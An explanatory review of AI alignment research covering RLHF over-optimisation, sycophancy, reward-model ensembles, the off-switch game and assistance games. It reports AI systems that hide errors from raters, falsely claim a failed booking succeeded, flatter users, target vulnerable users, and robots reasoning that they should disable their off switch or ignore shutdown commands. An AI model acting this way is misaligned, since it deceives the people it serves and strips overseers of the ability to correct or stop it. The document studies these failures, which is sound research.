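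This holds for every t, including the value that makes the right side smallest, √(2K)/σ. Substituting that value gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K). With σ equal to 1, a KL divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most 2, and a divergence of 8 allows at most 4.

The bound in terms of M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of those suit the prompt. Nothing is known about responses that were never compared, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Even a policy given the exact reward of every compared response could do no better than pick the best suitable one. The expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows slowly with the number of draws. It is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 draws and 4.9 for a million. The same algebra limits the expected gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

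Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large M and K, a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of about 1.4 of this limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which uses at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then looks for the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. This still works when raters make random mistakes, because each response's share of wins becomes reliable as the number of opponents grows.

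If data are the limit and the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 26%, a factor of √(12.6/8.0). Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would add about 17%. The increase is larger if few responses suit any one prompt. With p at 1%, the upper limit rises by about 45% between 3,000 and 300,000 comparisons.

By this formula, the tenfold saving in labels that Asghari and colleagues achieved corresponds to a gain only about 11% higher, the difference between using 20,000 comparisons and 200,000.

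### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-weight reward model as the judge. They took 1,000 prompts from users of a public chatbot site, had a small Qwen model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. With each model, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest true reward reached at any N.

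For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The results were similar for the larger reward models and for a method that approximates reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers. With added random mistakes that changed about a third of the labels, the √(log M) curve still explained about 95% or more of the variation.

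These results are convincing evidence that the benefit of more data shrinks quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% for the smallest reward model and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The calculation of a quarter also assumes that the measured gain is proportional to √(log M), but it need not be, because the fitted curves include a constant.

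The theory also leaves out much of what a neural network does. It treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. A real reward model is useful because it generalises to answers that nobody has compared, and the experiment relied on this by testing only new prompts. The theory represents generalisation only through p, which the researchers call a stylised measure. So the formula may describe real reward models well without the proof explaining why.

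Aouad and colleagues assume that someone chooses the pairs before seeing any rewards, which rules out active selection and repeated rounds of feedback. They have not yet tested the formula with human judgments or a trained policy. The theorem limits the best possible gain but doesn't predict the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed. The proof reaches a gain of this order by using the posterior average as the reward model. That model already discounts scores with little evidence behind them, so optimising it harder does not lower true reward on average.

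The formula fitted the overall results even though the judge's scores were noticeably lopsided for four prompts that the researchers examined. Rare, enormous errors would be a more serious departure from the bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward.

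Suppose the starting policy has a one in 100 million chance of writing an answer that gets a score of 10,000 from the reward model. A new policy gives that answer one time in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by 10, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.01. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by no more than about 0.14. A KL penalty would barely discourage the new policy, although its true reward has hardly changed.

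Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. They found that the scores of two public reward models looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of replies would require a KL divergence of more than 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true reward, and later reward models may have heavier tails.

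### Raters who cannot see everything

In all these experiments with a stand-in judge, the judge was right by definition, so Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the mismatch between what raters choose and what people want. As an example of this mismatch, they mention a simulated robot hand from OpenAI's early work on human feedback. The hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball to raters who saw only a picture.

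In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when raters see only part of what a system did. They assume that a rater forms a belief about what probably happened and makes noisy-rational choices based on it. Standard RLHF does not account for the difference between this belief and the facts, so even with unlimited comparisons it trains the policy to do what looks best to the rater.

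One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −6, because it is harder for the user to fix. Not trying is worth 0. An assistant that leaves errors visible earns 1 on average, and one that hides them earns 0.

The rater sees only a log. If the installation isn't in the log, either the assistant didn't try or it hid a failure. A trusting rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values an empty log at −1.2. Hiding errors then seems to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 2.4, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. Leaving errors visible would look better only if the rater were more than two-thirds sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

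Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better because it leads raters to overestimate it more. Too much suspicion from raters causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious rater may take the silence as a sign that the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. They prove that if what raters see has no random element, a policy that looks best to them without being best must show at least one of these problems.

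A better model of the human rater is part of the remedy. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four small simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the feedback contained too little information because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had been set to hide errors. The algorithm therefore could not infer separate values for the two from the rater's choices. In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about them do little harm when the feedback would determine the reward if the beliefs were known exactly.

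When the raters themselves are wrong, the reward model may still predict their judgements accurately and with little uncertainty. Lowering the reward of answers whose predicted reward is uncertain, which Hahami and colleagues recommend as a remedy for over-optimisation, would then not help much.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

Raters can also be biased about things they see clearly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies chatbots that agree with a user's false belief, and shows that optimisation increases any behaviour that is more common among answers with high rewards. This increase can be rapid, because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β).

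Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time before training, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. With a penalty weight β of 1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, so the chatbot agrees 54% of the time. With β at 0.5, it agrees 76% of the time, and with β at 0.1, it nearly always agrees. A chatbot that almost never agreed before training would change much less under a strong penalty.

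To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a false belief to factual questions, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N made a chatbot agree more often on those questions and correct the user more often on the rest. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on which kind of answer the reward model scores higher.

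They calculate the smallest change that would prevent the increase, which is a penalty on agreement just large enough to cancel its advantage. In the example above, the penalty would be 1 point. They have not trained a chatbot this way. The penalty also requires a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, and a policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer to see it confirmed. They haven't tested this. If they are right, it is a problem for Russell's proposal, in which a machine keeps learning from the people it serves. Independent raters would be less likely to share each user's mistakes, but they would know less about what that user wants.

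### Training on users' approval

A model trained on feedback from its users may also learn which of them are easiest to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama chatbot on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot already had safety training and at the start behaved well in most of the test situations.

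In one situation, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs, and approved of encouragement, so it learned to give it. The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2% of these users responded well to encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from their descriptions, encouraged them, and gave everyone else appropriate answers.

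Personalisation can lead to this behaviour when a person's approval is a poor guide to their interests. Behaviour aimed at so few people is also hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to detect.

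The experiments show that a small group of users can be enough to teach a chatbot harmful behaviour, and that the remedy can make the behaviour harder to see. They do not show how often this would happen with real people, because language models played all the users and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble.

OpenAI had a much milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

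A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company calls this an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

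OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials count thumbs-up ratings among their measures of success. If users reward flattery, the same bias affects both the training and the test. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it. It has since said that it will block releases over such problems based on testers' judgment, even when the user trials look good.

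## Acting on an uncertain reward: caution, deference and the off switch

Over-optimisation happens largely because training treats every score from a reward model as equally reliable. A system that measures its own uncertainty can give doubtful scores less weight, which researchers call pessimism, or defer to a person on doubtful cases. Experiments on training language models have mostly tried pessimism, whereas Russell's argument that uncertain machines would be safe depends on deference.

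### A price for disagreement

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2 and the minimum is −2. Training needs a single number, and Hahami and colleagues propose

effective reward = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where r stands for each model's score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β equal to 1, exp(−r) is 0.135 for each of the eight favourable models and 7.39 for each of the two critics. The average is 0.8 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.59, and minus its logarithm is −0.46. If all ten models gave another answer 0.5, its effective reward would also be 0.5. Averaging would favour the disputed answer, while this formula favours the undisputed one.

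The formula comes from imagining an opponent who reweights the models to minimize the weighted average plus a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the original ones. In this example, the opponent does best by raising the critics' share from 20% to 93%. This lowers the weighted average to −1.73, and the penalty adds 1.27, for a total of −0.46.

If β is high, the opponent can't afford to change much and the effective reward is close to the average. If β is low, the effective reward approaches the minimum. When the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the average minus the variance divided by 2β. Researchers had already been using the average, the minimum and the variance penalty as separate rules of thumb. The ten scores here have a variance of 2.56, which gives these results:

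| β | Hahami and colleagues' formula | Average minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

The two rules agree when β is high. At β = 0.25, the variance penalty gives a reward far below −2, lower than any model's score for the answer. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default, because a handful of scores is only enough to estimate their average and a rough variance.

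Pessimism lowers the chatbot's reward when the majority is right. Suppose a chatbot starts out choosing equally between the disputed answer and the undisputed one, which has a true reward of 0.5. With β at 1, training on the average raises the disputed answer's share to 67%, while training on the effective reward lowers it to 28%. If the critics are right and the disputed answer is worth −2, the chatbot's average true reward is −1.17 after training on the average and −0.19 after pessimistic training. If the majority is right and the answer is worth 2, the figures are 1.50 and 0.91, respectively. Pessimism therefore gives a higher reward overall only if the critics are right in more than three out of eight such cases, though they make up just a fifth of the models.

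If the ten models were a fair sample from the posterior, the critics would be right a fifth of the time, and averaging would be better than pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also show that one standard way of treating reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference leads to an optimistic formula, which would give the disputed answer a score of 1.78. The case for pessimism is that the models are not a fair sample. They tend to be too alike, and a policy searching for high scores will find the answers that most of them score too highly.

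### What ensembles achieved

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared averaging, the minimum and a variance penalty. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model stood in for people. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models built on the same pretrained network. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree roughly that often.

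They first used best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Ensembles ended with a true reward about 30% higher than that of single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With the minimum or the variance penalty, true reward never fell as N grew. With averaging, it fell when the labels were noisy, since one model that badly overrates an answer can pull the average up.

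In reinforcement learning, both pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably limited how much the policy improved. The ensembles also helped with larger reward models and with more data, so they were not just a substitute for scale.

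Eisenstein and colleagues, however, trained their reward models on human comparisons for two of their three tasks and found that taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores was worse than using the average, the median or the average minus one standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues explain that taking the minimum discards every score but one, which is a poor choice when an ensemble is small or its members are alike.

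Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more, especially under a weak KL penalty, and pessimism works only when the models disagree. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, but the policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when training rewarded factual accuracy and too wordy when it rewarded overall quality. Assistants trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats.

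Later work reduced the computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output heads on one shared network protected a policy about as well as three complete reward models, with one pass through the training data instead of three. But the heads share even more of their network than Coste and colleagues' five models did, so they probably share more errors.

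Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain mathematically why ensembles help with some errors and not others. They study the best possible policy under a KL penalty and show that its loss of true reward from errors in the learned reward can grow exponentially as the errors grow or the penalty weakens. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to the one the true reward would produce, but adding models does not remove the loss from an error they all share.

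Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging ten models reduces the variance to 0.1. If half of each model's variance comes from an error they all share, averaging ten models reduces it only to 0.55, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. Pessimism can't remove the shared error either. If all ten models give a harmful answer a score of 2, the average, the minimum and Hahami and colleagues' formula all give 2.

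Hahami and colleagues list several newer forms of pessimism, such as training the reward model itself to be pessimistic or using the lower end of a learned distribution of rewards. They also mention a system that sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model to judge. This goes beyond pessimism because it adds new information instead of only lowering the answer's score.

### Changing less, and being stopped

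A machine can also be cautious about what it changes. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell considers a robot that has an incomplete objective but leaves everything the objective omits unchanged. He proves that such a robot avoids the unlimited losses that incomplete objectives can otherwise cause, because any improvement in its score is then a real improvement. But nobody can list everything the objective omits, so it is hard to tell the robot what to leave alone.

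People could instead revise the objective at regular intervals. Hadfield-Menell shows that a well-chosen incomplete objective guarantees improvement near the current situation, provided the robot doesn't waste resources. If the robot also changes the world slowly enough for people to react, they can replace the objective before it stops being a good guide. This assumes that people can always stop the robot or give it a new objective, but a robot that simply maximises its current objective has no reason to let them.

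### The off-switch game

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell analysed the off-switch game to find out when a robot would have a reason to let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action. It can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what the action is worth to her.

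Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Acting immediately is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and the human allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. Waiting is therefore worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

The difference between waiting and acting is 10(1 − p − e), so waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p. The robot should leave the decision to the human as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it would be by going ahead. With e at 10%, the values are:

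| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting immediately | Waiting for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 |

As the robot becomes more confident, it has less reason to defer, and eventually none. At 95% confidence, about two-thirds of the human's switch presses would be mistakes, so the robot would calculate that it should disable the switch.

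If the human never makes mistakes, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But a machine should not defer to everyone. The researchers say it would be irresponsible to give a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

They also consider noisy-rational humans. If the robot's belief about the value of the action is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

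σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to the value) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot).

Suppose a human would allow an action worth 1 about 73% of the time, and a robot estimates that its action is worth 1, with standard deviation σ. Waiting for the human's decision is better than acting immediately by about 0.2 if σ is 2, but worse by about 0.2 if σ is 0.5. With the smaller σ, the robot has less to learn from the human and more to lose from the human pressing the off switch by mistake.

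Designers can't solve this by making a robot less certain than the evidence justifies. In Russell and his co-authors' simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Two later papers strengthen the theory behind the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to other kinds of belief and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reformulates it for people who have limited rationality and cannot compare some of their options. The main danger is still a robot that is too sure what the human wants and believes she is irrational.

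### Why pessimism does not produce deference

The robot in this game waits because the human's decision depends on what the action is worth. If the switch instead cut the power at random 30% of the time, regardless of the action, an action with an expected value of 2 would be worth only 1.4, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

A variance penalty in training gives a system no reason to accept shutdown. The penalty lowers the scores of uncertain actions, but nothing a person does later can change those scores. Suppose an action is good with probability 60%, and its value has a mean of 2 and a variance of 96. With β at 100, the penalised reward is 1.52, so a policy that maximises it takes the action. With β at 10, the penalised reward is −2.8, so the policy avoids the action. Neither policy gains anything by letting the human choose, although her choice would have an expected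 value of 5 if her error rate e were 10%.

Pessimism might still discourage a system from tampering with its off switch, if tampering is unlike anything people have compared and therefore gets a low score. But the same pessimism could lead the system to avoid an unfamiliar shutdown procedure.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

The case for deference assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can undermine it. In the paper's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the programmers get a sign wrong and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54.

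The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and treats the human's orders as evidence about it. But the risky action seems better to it than the safe one for both values of θ, so no order can change its decision. The human loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the robot does more harm than good on average, whatever the human does. An off switch makes no difference, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it.

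Carey then considers a robot with a built-in rule to obey shutdown commands. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This strategy earns 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can give the shutdown command, the faulty version takes it.

Changing the reward for shutdown doesn't reliably fix this. If the reward is large, even a robot that works properly will switch itself off. Designers could instead set the shutdown reward equal to what the robot would have received by continuing, an approach called utility indifference. The robot then has no reason to resist once someone can press the button. But it will still avoid the button if doing so brings even a small benefit, such as being able to reuse its hardware.

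Carey argues that an off switch is for occasions when every other safeguard has failed, so it should not depend on the robot having the right prior and reward function. He suggests looking for designs in which shutdown works as long as one small, verified part of the system works.

Errors shared across reward models could do the same damage as the wrong sign. If a robot used an ensemble of these models as its belief about the reward, and every model scored a harmful action highly, the robot would be almost certain that the action was good. By the calculation above, it would then treat an attempt to switch it off as a human mistake.

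### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that even a robot that starts out uncertain has a better option than deferring. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, and reports a short exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

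In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the action only from whether the human presses the switch, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Suppose it could disable the switch, study people until it knew whether the action was good, and then decide. With p at 60% and e at 10%, learning first is worth 6, compared with 5 for waiting for the human, because the robot then takes the action exactly when it is good.

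Eventually such a robot will have learned everything worth the effort of learning. It will then maximise the average of the goals it still considers possible, and so behave like a machine with a fixed objective. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. People need the off switch only if the robot ends up with the wrong goal, and in that case the switch won't help.

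The blog's example is an AI that wrongly believes people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but is unsure which colour that is. This uncertainty need not lead it to let people take over. They would get the colour right, but the AI can ask them for the colour and then resist their attempts to take over.

Russell replied that the example requires a machine completely certain of something false. That could happen only if its prior gave zero probability to everything else people might want, which his rule against zero probabilities is meant to prevent. Even if the prior left out the true goal, he argued, it might include one that would give people 99.9% of the possible value if the machine pursued it, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is itself an action. Under the off-switch argument, the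 machine should announce its plan and let people decide unless it is sure that observing is harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can write down today to settle on an average goal far from what they want, with disastrous results. In Astral Codex Ten's view, the disagreement depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

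Rohin Shah thinks that Yudkowsky's objection, like Carey's, matters only when the machine's beliefs about the reward are wrong. By the time a machine with good beliefs had nothing left to learn, it would know that people don't want to be killed and do want to be happy, so acting on its beliefs should turn out well. The objections are worrying if nobody can write down even a reasonable prior, but he considers that a strong claim. He is also not very troubled by a robot that disables its off switch and then only watches until it understands what people want. But he agrees with Carey that a robot with wrong beliefs would quite likely ignore shutdown commands, and he isn't sure that people could correct enough of its mistakes as they appeared.

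Russell's rule against zero probabilities works well if the evidence favors the true goal. Suppose the true goal starts with a probability of one in a million, and each observation is eight times as likely under that goal as under the alternatives. After seven observations, the true goal is about twice as probable as all the others together. But suppose the robot has the wrong model of how people choose, so that each observation seems twice as likely under some false goal as under the true one. If the two goals start out equally probable, 20 observations make the false one about a million times as probable as the true one, even though the true goal's probability never reaches zero.

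Shah notes that a wrong model of how behaviour relates to preferences could cause trouble even if the prior is good. Armstrong and Mindermann's work on separating goals from mistakes supports this concern, because watching more behaviour does not reveal which model is right. Russell's rule therefore deals with goals missing from the prior but not with a wrong model of the human. The rule is also hard to apply to a neural network, because the network's pretrained features can rule out a preference without anyone noticing.

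The 99.9% argument depends on what kind of mistake the machine makes. Russell defines a near miss by its results, and a goal that gave people 99.9% of the possible value would be good enough. But a goal can describe what people want almost correctly and still lead to terrible results, as Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete objectives shows.

### Shutdown as a separate rule

A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off. Researchers often judge corrigibility by five criteria that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximises can satisfy all five in every environment where the agent can shut down, rewire itself or cause a catastrophe.

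It proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority. The safety rewards first rule out actions that interfere with shutdown or risk catastrophe, and the agent then compares the remaining actions by how well they do its task. No gain on the task can therefore outweigh a shutdown command. This is close to what Carey recommends, because obedience no longer depends on the task reward being right. The safety rewards still have to detect interference, and if a neural network learned them from human comparisons, they could have the same blind spots as any other reward model.

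## Solving assistance games directly with deep networks

RLHF uses one network to learn what people want and another to act on it. In Russell's assistance game, a single machine does both jobs, so its plans can account for what it will learn later. For years researchers could solve only very small versions of the game. In 2025 a deep network learned to play a much larger one well enough to help real people.

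### One plan for learning and acting

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for combining the two jobs. Shah explained the argument on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot can't reach her to ask. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot should make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and finish the pie.

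Suppose the right pie is worth 10 to Alice and a wrong one is worth nothing. The crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another, and each hour she waits subtracts 2. If the robot guesses the filling and has the pie ready when she arrives, it earns 3.3 on average. If it does nothing until she arrives, then asks and makes the whole pie, it earns 6. If it makes the crust before she arrives and then asks, it earns 8.

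A system that has to finish learning the reward before it acts can't form the best of these plans. Giving the planner a full probability distribution over rewards doesn't solve the problem, because the planner still can't ask questions. Shah and his co-authors showed that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted assistance game in which all communication comes before any action.

According to Shah, a robot that learns and plans at the same time has two further advantages. It asks only questions that matter for its plans, whereas a robot designed only to learn an accurate reward function might ask Alice irrelevant questions, such as where she would hide if Martians landed. A robot that does both can also learn from what people do while it is helping them. For example, if it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie while it is loading the dishwasher, it can get out the mixing bowl.

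These arguments concern ideal players. Shah says the paper is about whether optimal behaviour in the game is what people would want, not how to achieve it. He also distinguishes what a system does from how engineers train it, and thinks human feedback could train a system to behave like the pie robot. He therefore objects to finishing the reward before the work begins, not to learning from human feedback as such. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system avoided part of this problem by refitting its reward model during training, but its policy never planned around what it was going to learn.

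### Two networks collecting fruit

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, used deep networks for both players. Most of their games took place on a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds, such as lemons and plums. One network, the principal, played the human's role and was told which kind to collect. The other, the assistant, usually was not told. Both players gained 1 point for each correct object collected and lost 1 for each wrong one. A game lasted ten moves, and the players could communicate only by moving.

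The assistant learned to watch the principal without being programmed to, because that was how it could find out the target. In one version, each move by the principal reduced the score by 0.4 points. The pair averaged 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 for a principal playing alone, and the assistant did nearly all the collecting. It could work out the target from the principal's first moves or from the principal staying still.

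When the players could see only the cells next to them, the assistant followed the principal until one of the principal's moves revealed the target. In a smaller game with one object, the assistant knew the target only half the time. When it didn't know, it learned to step into the principal's view, which worked as a question, and the principal learned to answer by moving closer to the object if it was worth collecting.

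Ten people then took the principal's place in a version that used images. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while two networks playing together averaged 4.6. People scored lower than the network principal because the assistant collected only the wrong fruit in 12% of games. In the other games, they did as well as the network principal had.

The assistant had learned to interpret the movements of a network, which can have habits that no person shares. In one experiment, each pair of networks tended to open every game with the same move, but that move differed between training runs. Woodward and colleagues suggest training the assistant with many different partners. Still, guessing wrong in 12% of games is a lot when there are only two possible goals.

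### More than 10^400 possible houses

Laidlaw and colleagues moved to a game with far more possible goals, over 10^400, which is far too many to list. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds air or one of nine materials. Only the human can see the blueprint of the house. The blueprints came from houses that people had designed for an earlier study, and the researchers kept some back for testing.

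Both players gain 1 point for every block they place or break that brings the building closer to the blueprint, and lose 1 for every block that takes it further away. If the assistant assigns probability p to a block belonging somewhere, placing it there earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. To maximize immediate reward alone, the assistant should place the block only if p is above one half.

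The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but it was almost useless as an assistant. An untrained assistant is usually wrong about where blocks go. If one guess in ten is right, it loses an average of 0.8 points per block, so the easiest thing for it to learn early on is to stop building.

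PPO has trouble learning anything subtler later on because the reward also depends on what the human does, a sensible guess sometimes loses a point, and a game can last 1,500 steps. This table shows the results on new houses with a simulated human partner.

| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0.0% |
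| PPO without memory | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous. The assistant and the human would no longer share a reward, so the assistant might get more reward by stopping the human from working and doing the work itself.

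### Predicting the goal and planning ahead

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves. Simulating a move requires the resulting state and reward, but in an assistance game both depend on a goal the assistant can't observe.

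AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs. Two come from AlphaZero: a policy that suggests actions and an estimate of future reward. The third predicts the human's next action, and the fourth gives a probability for each block type at each position. This last output is the assistant's belief about the goal, and it takes only 11,000 numbers instead of one for each of 10^400 houses. Each step of a simulation works like this:

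1. The search picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that did well in earlier simulations and promising ones it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action at random from the network's prediction.
3. It calculates the new arrangement of blocks and the expected reward, averaged over the belief about the goal.
4. The network takes in the longer history, including the imagined human action, and produces a new belief.

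Because of the last step, the assistant can plan around what it expects to learn, as the pie robot does.

The network learns its belief without applying Bayes' rule. During training the simulator knows the blueprint, so the researchers can penalise the network by −log of the probability it gave to the correct block. Suppose that in 70% of training games with the same history so far, a certain position should hold stone. If the network predicts stone with probability p, its average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.7. A perfectly trained network would therefore output, for each position, the posterior that Bayes' rule gives, with the training houses as the prior and the simulated human as the human model. A real network only approximates this. For example, the researchers' network tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so they added a penalty for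 moving away from its earlier predictions. The assistant built about 25% of the house with this penalty and 18% without it.

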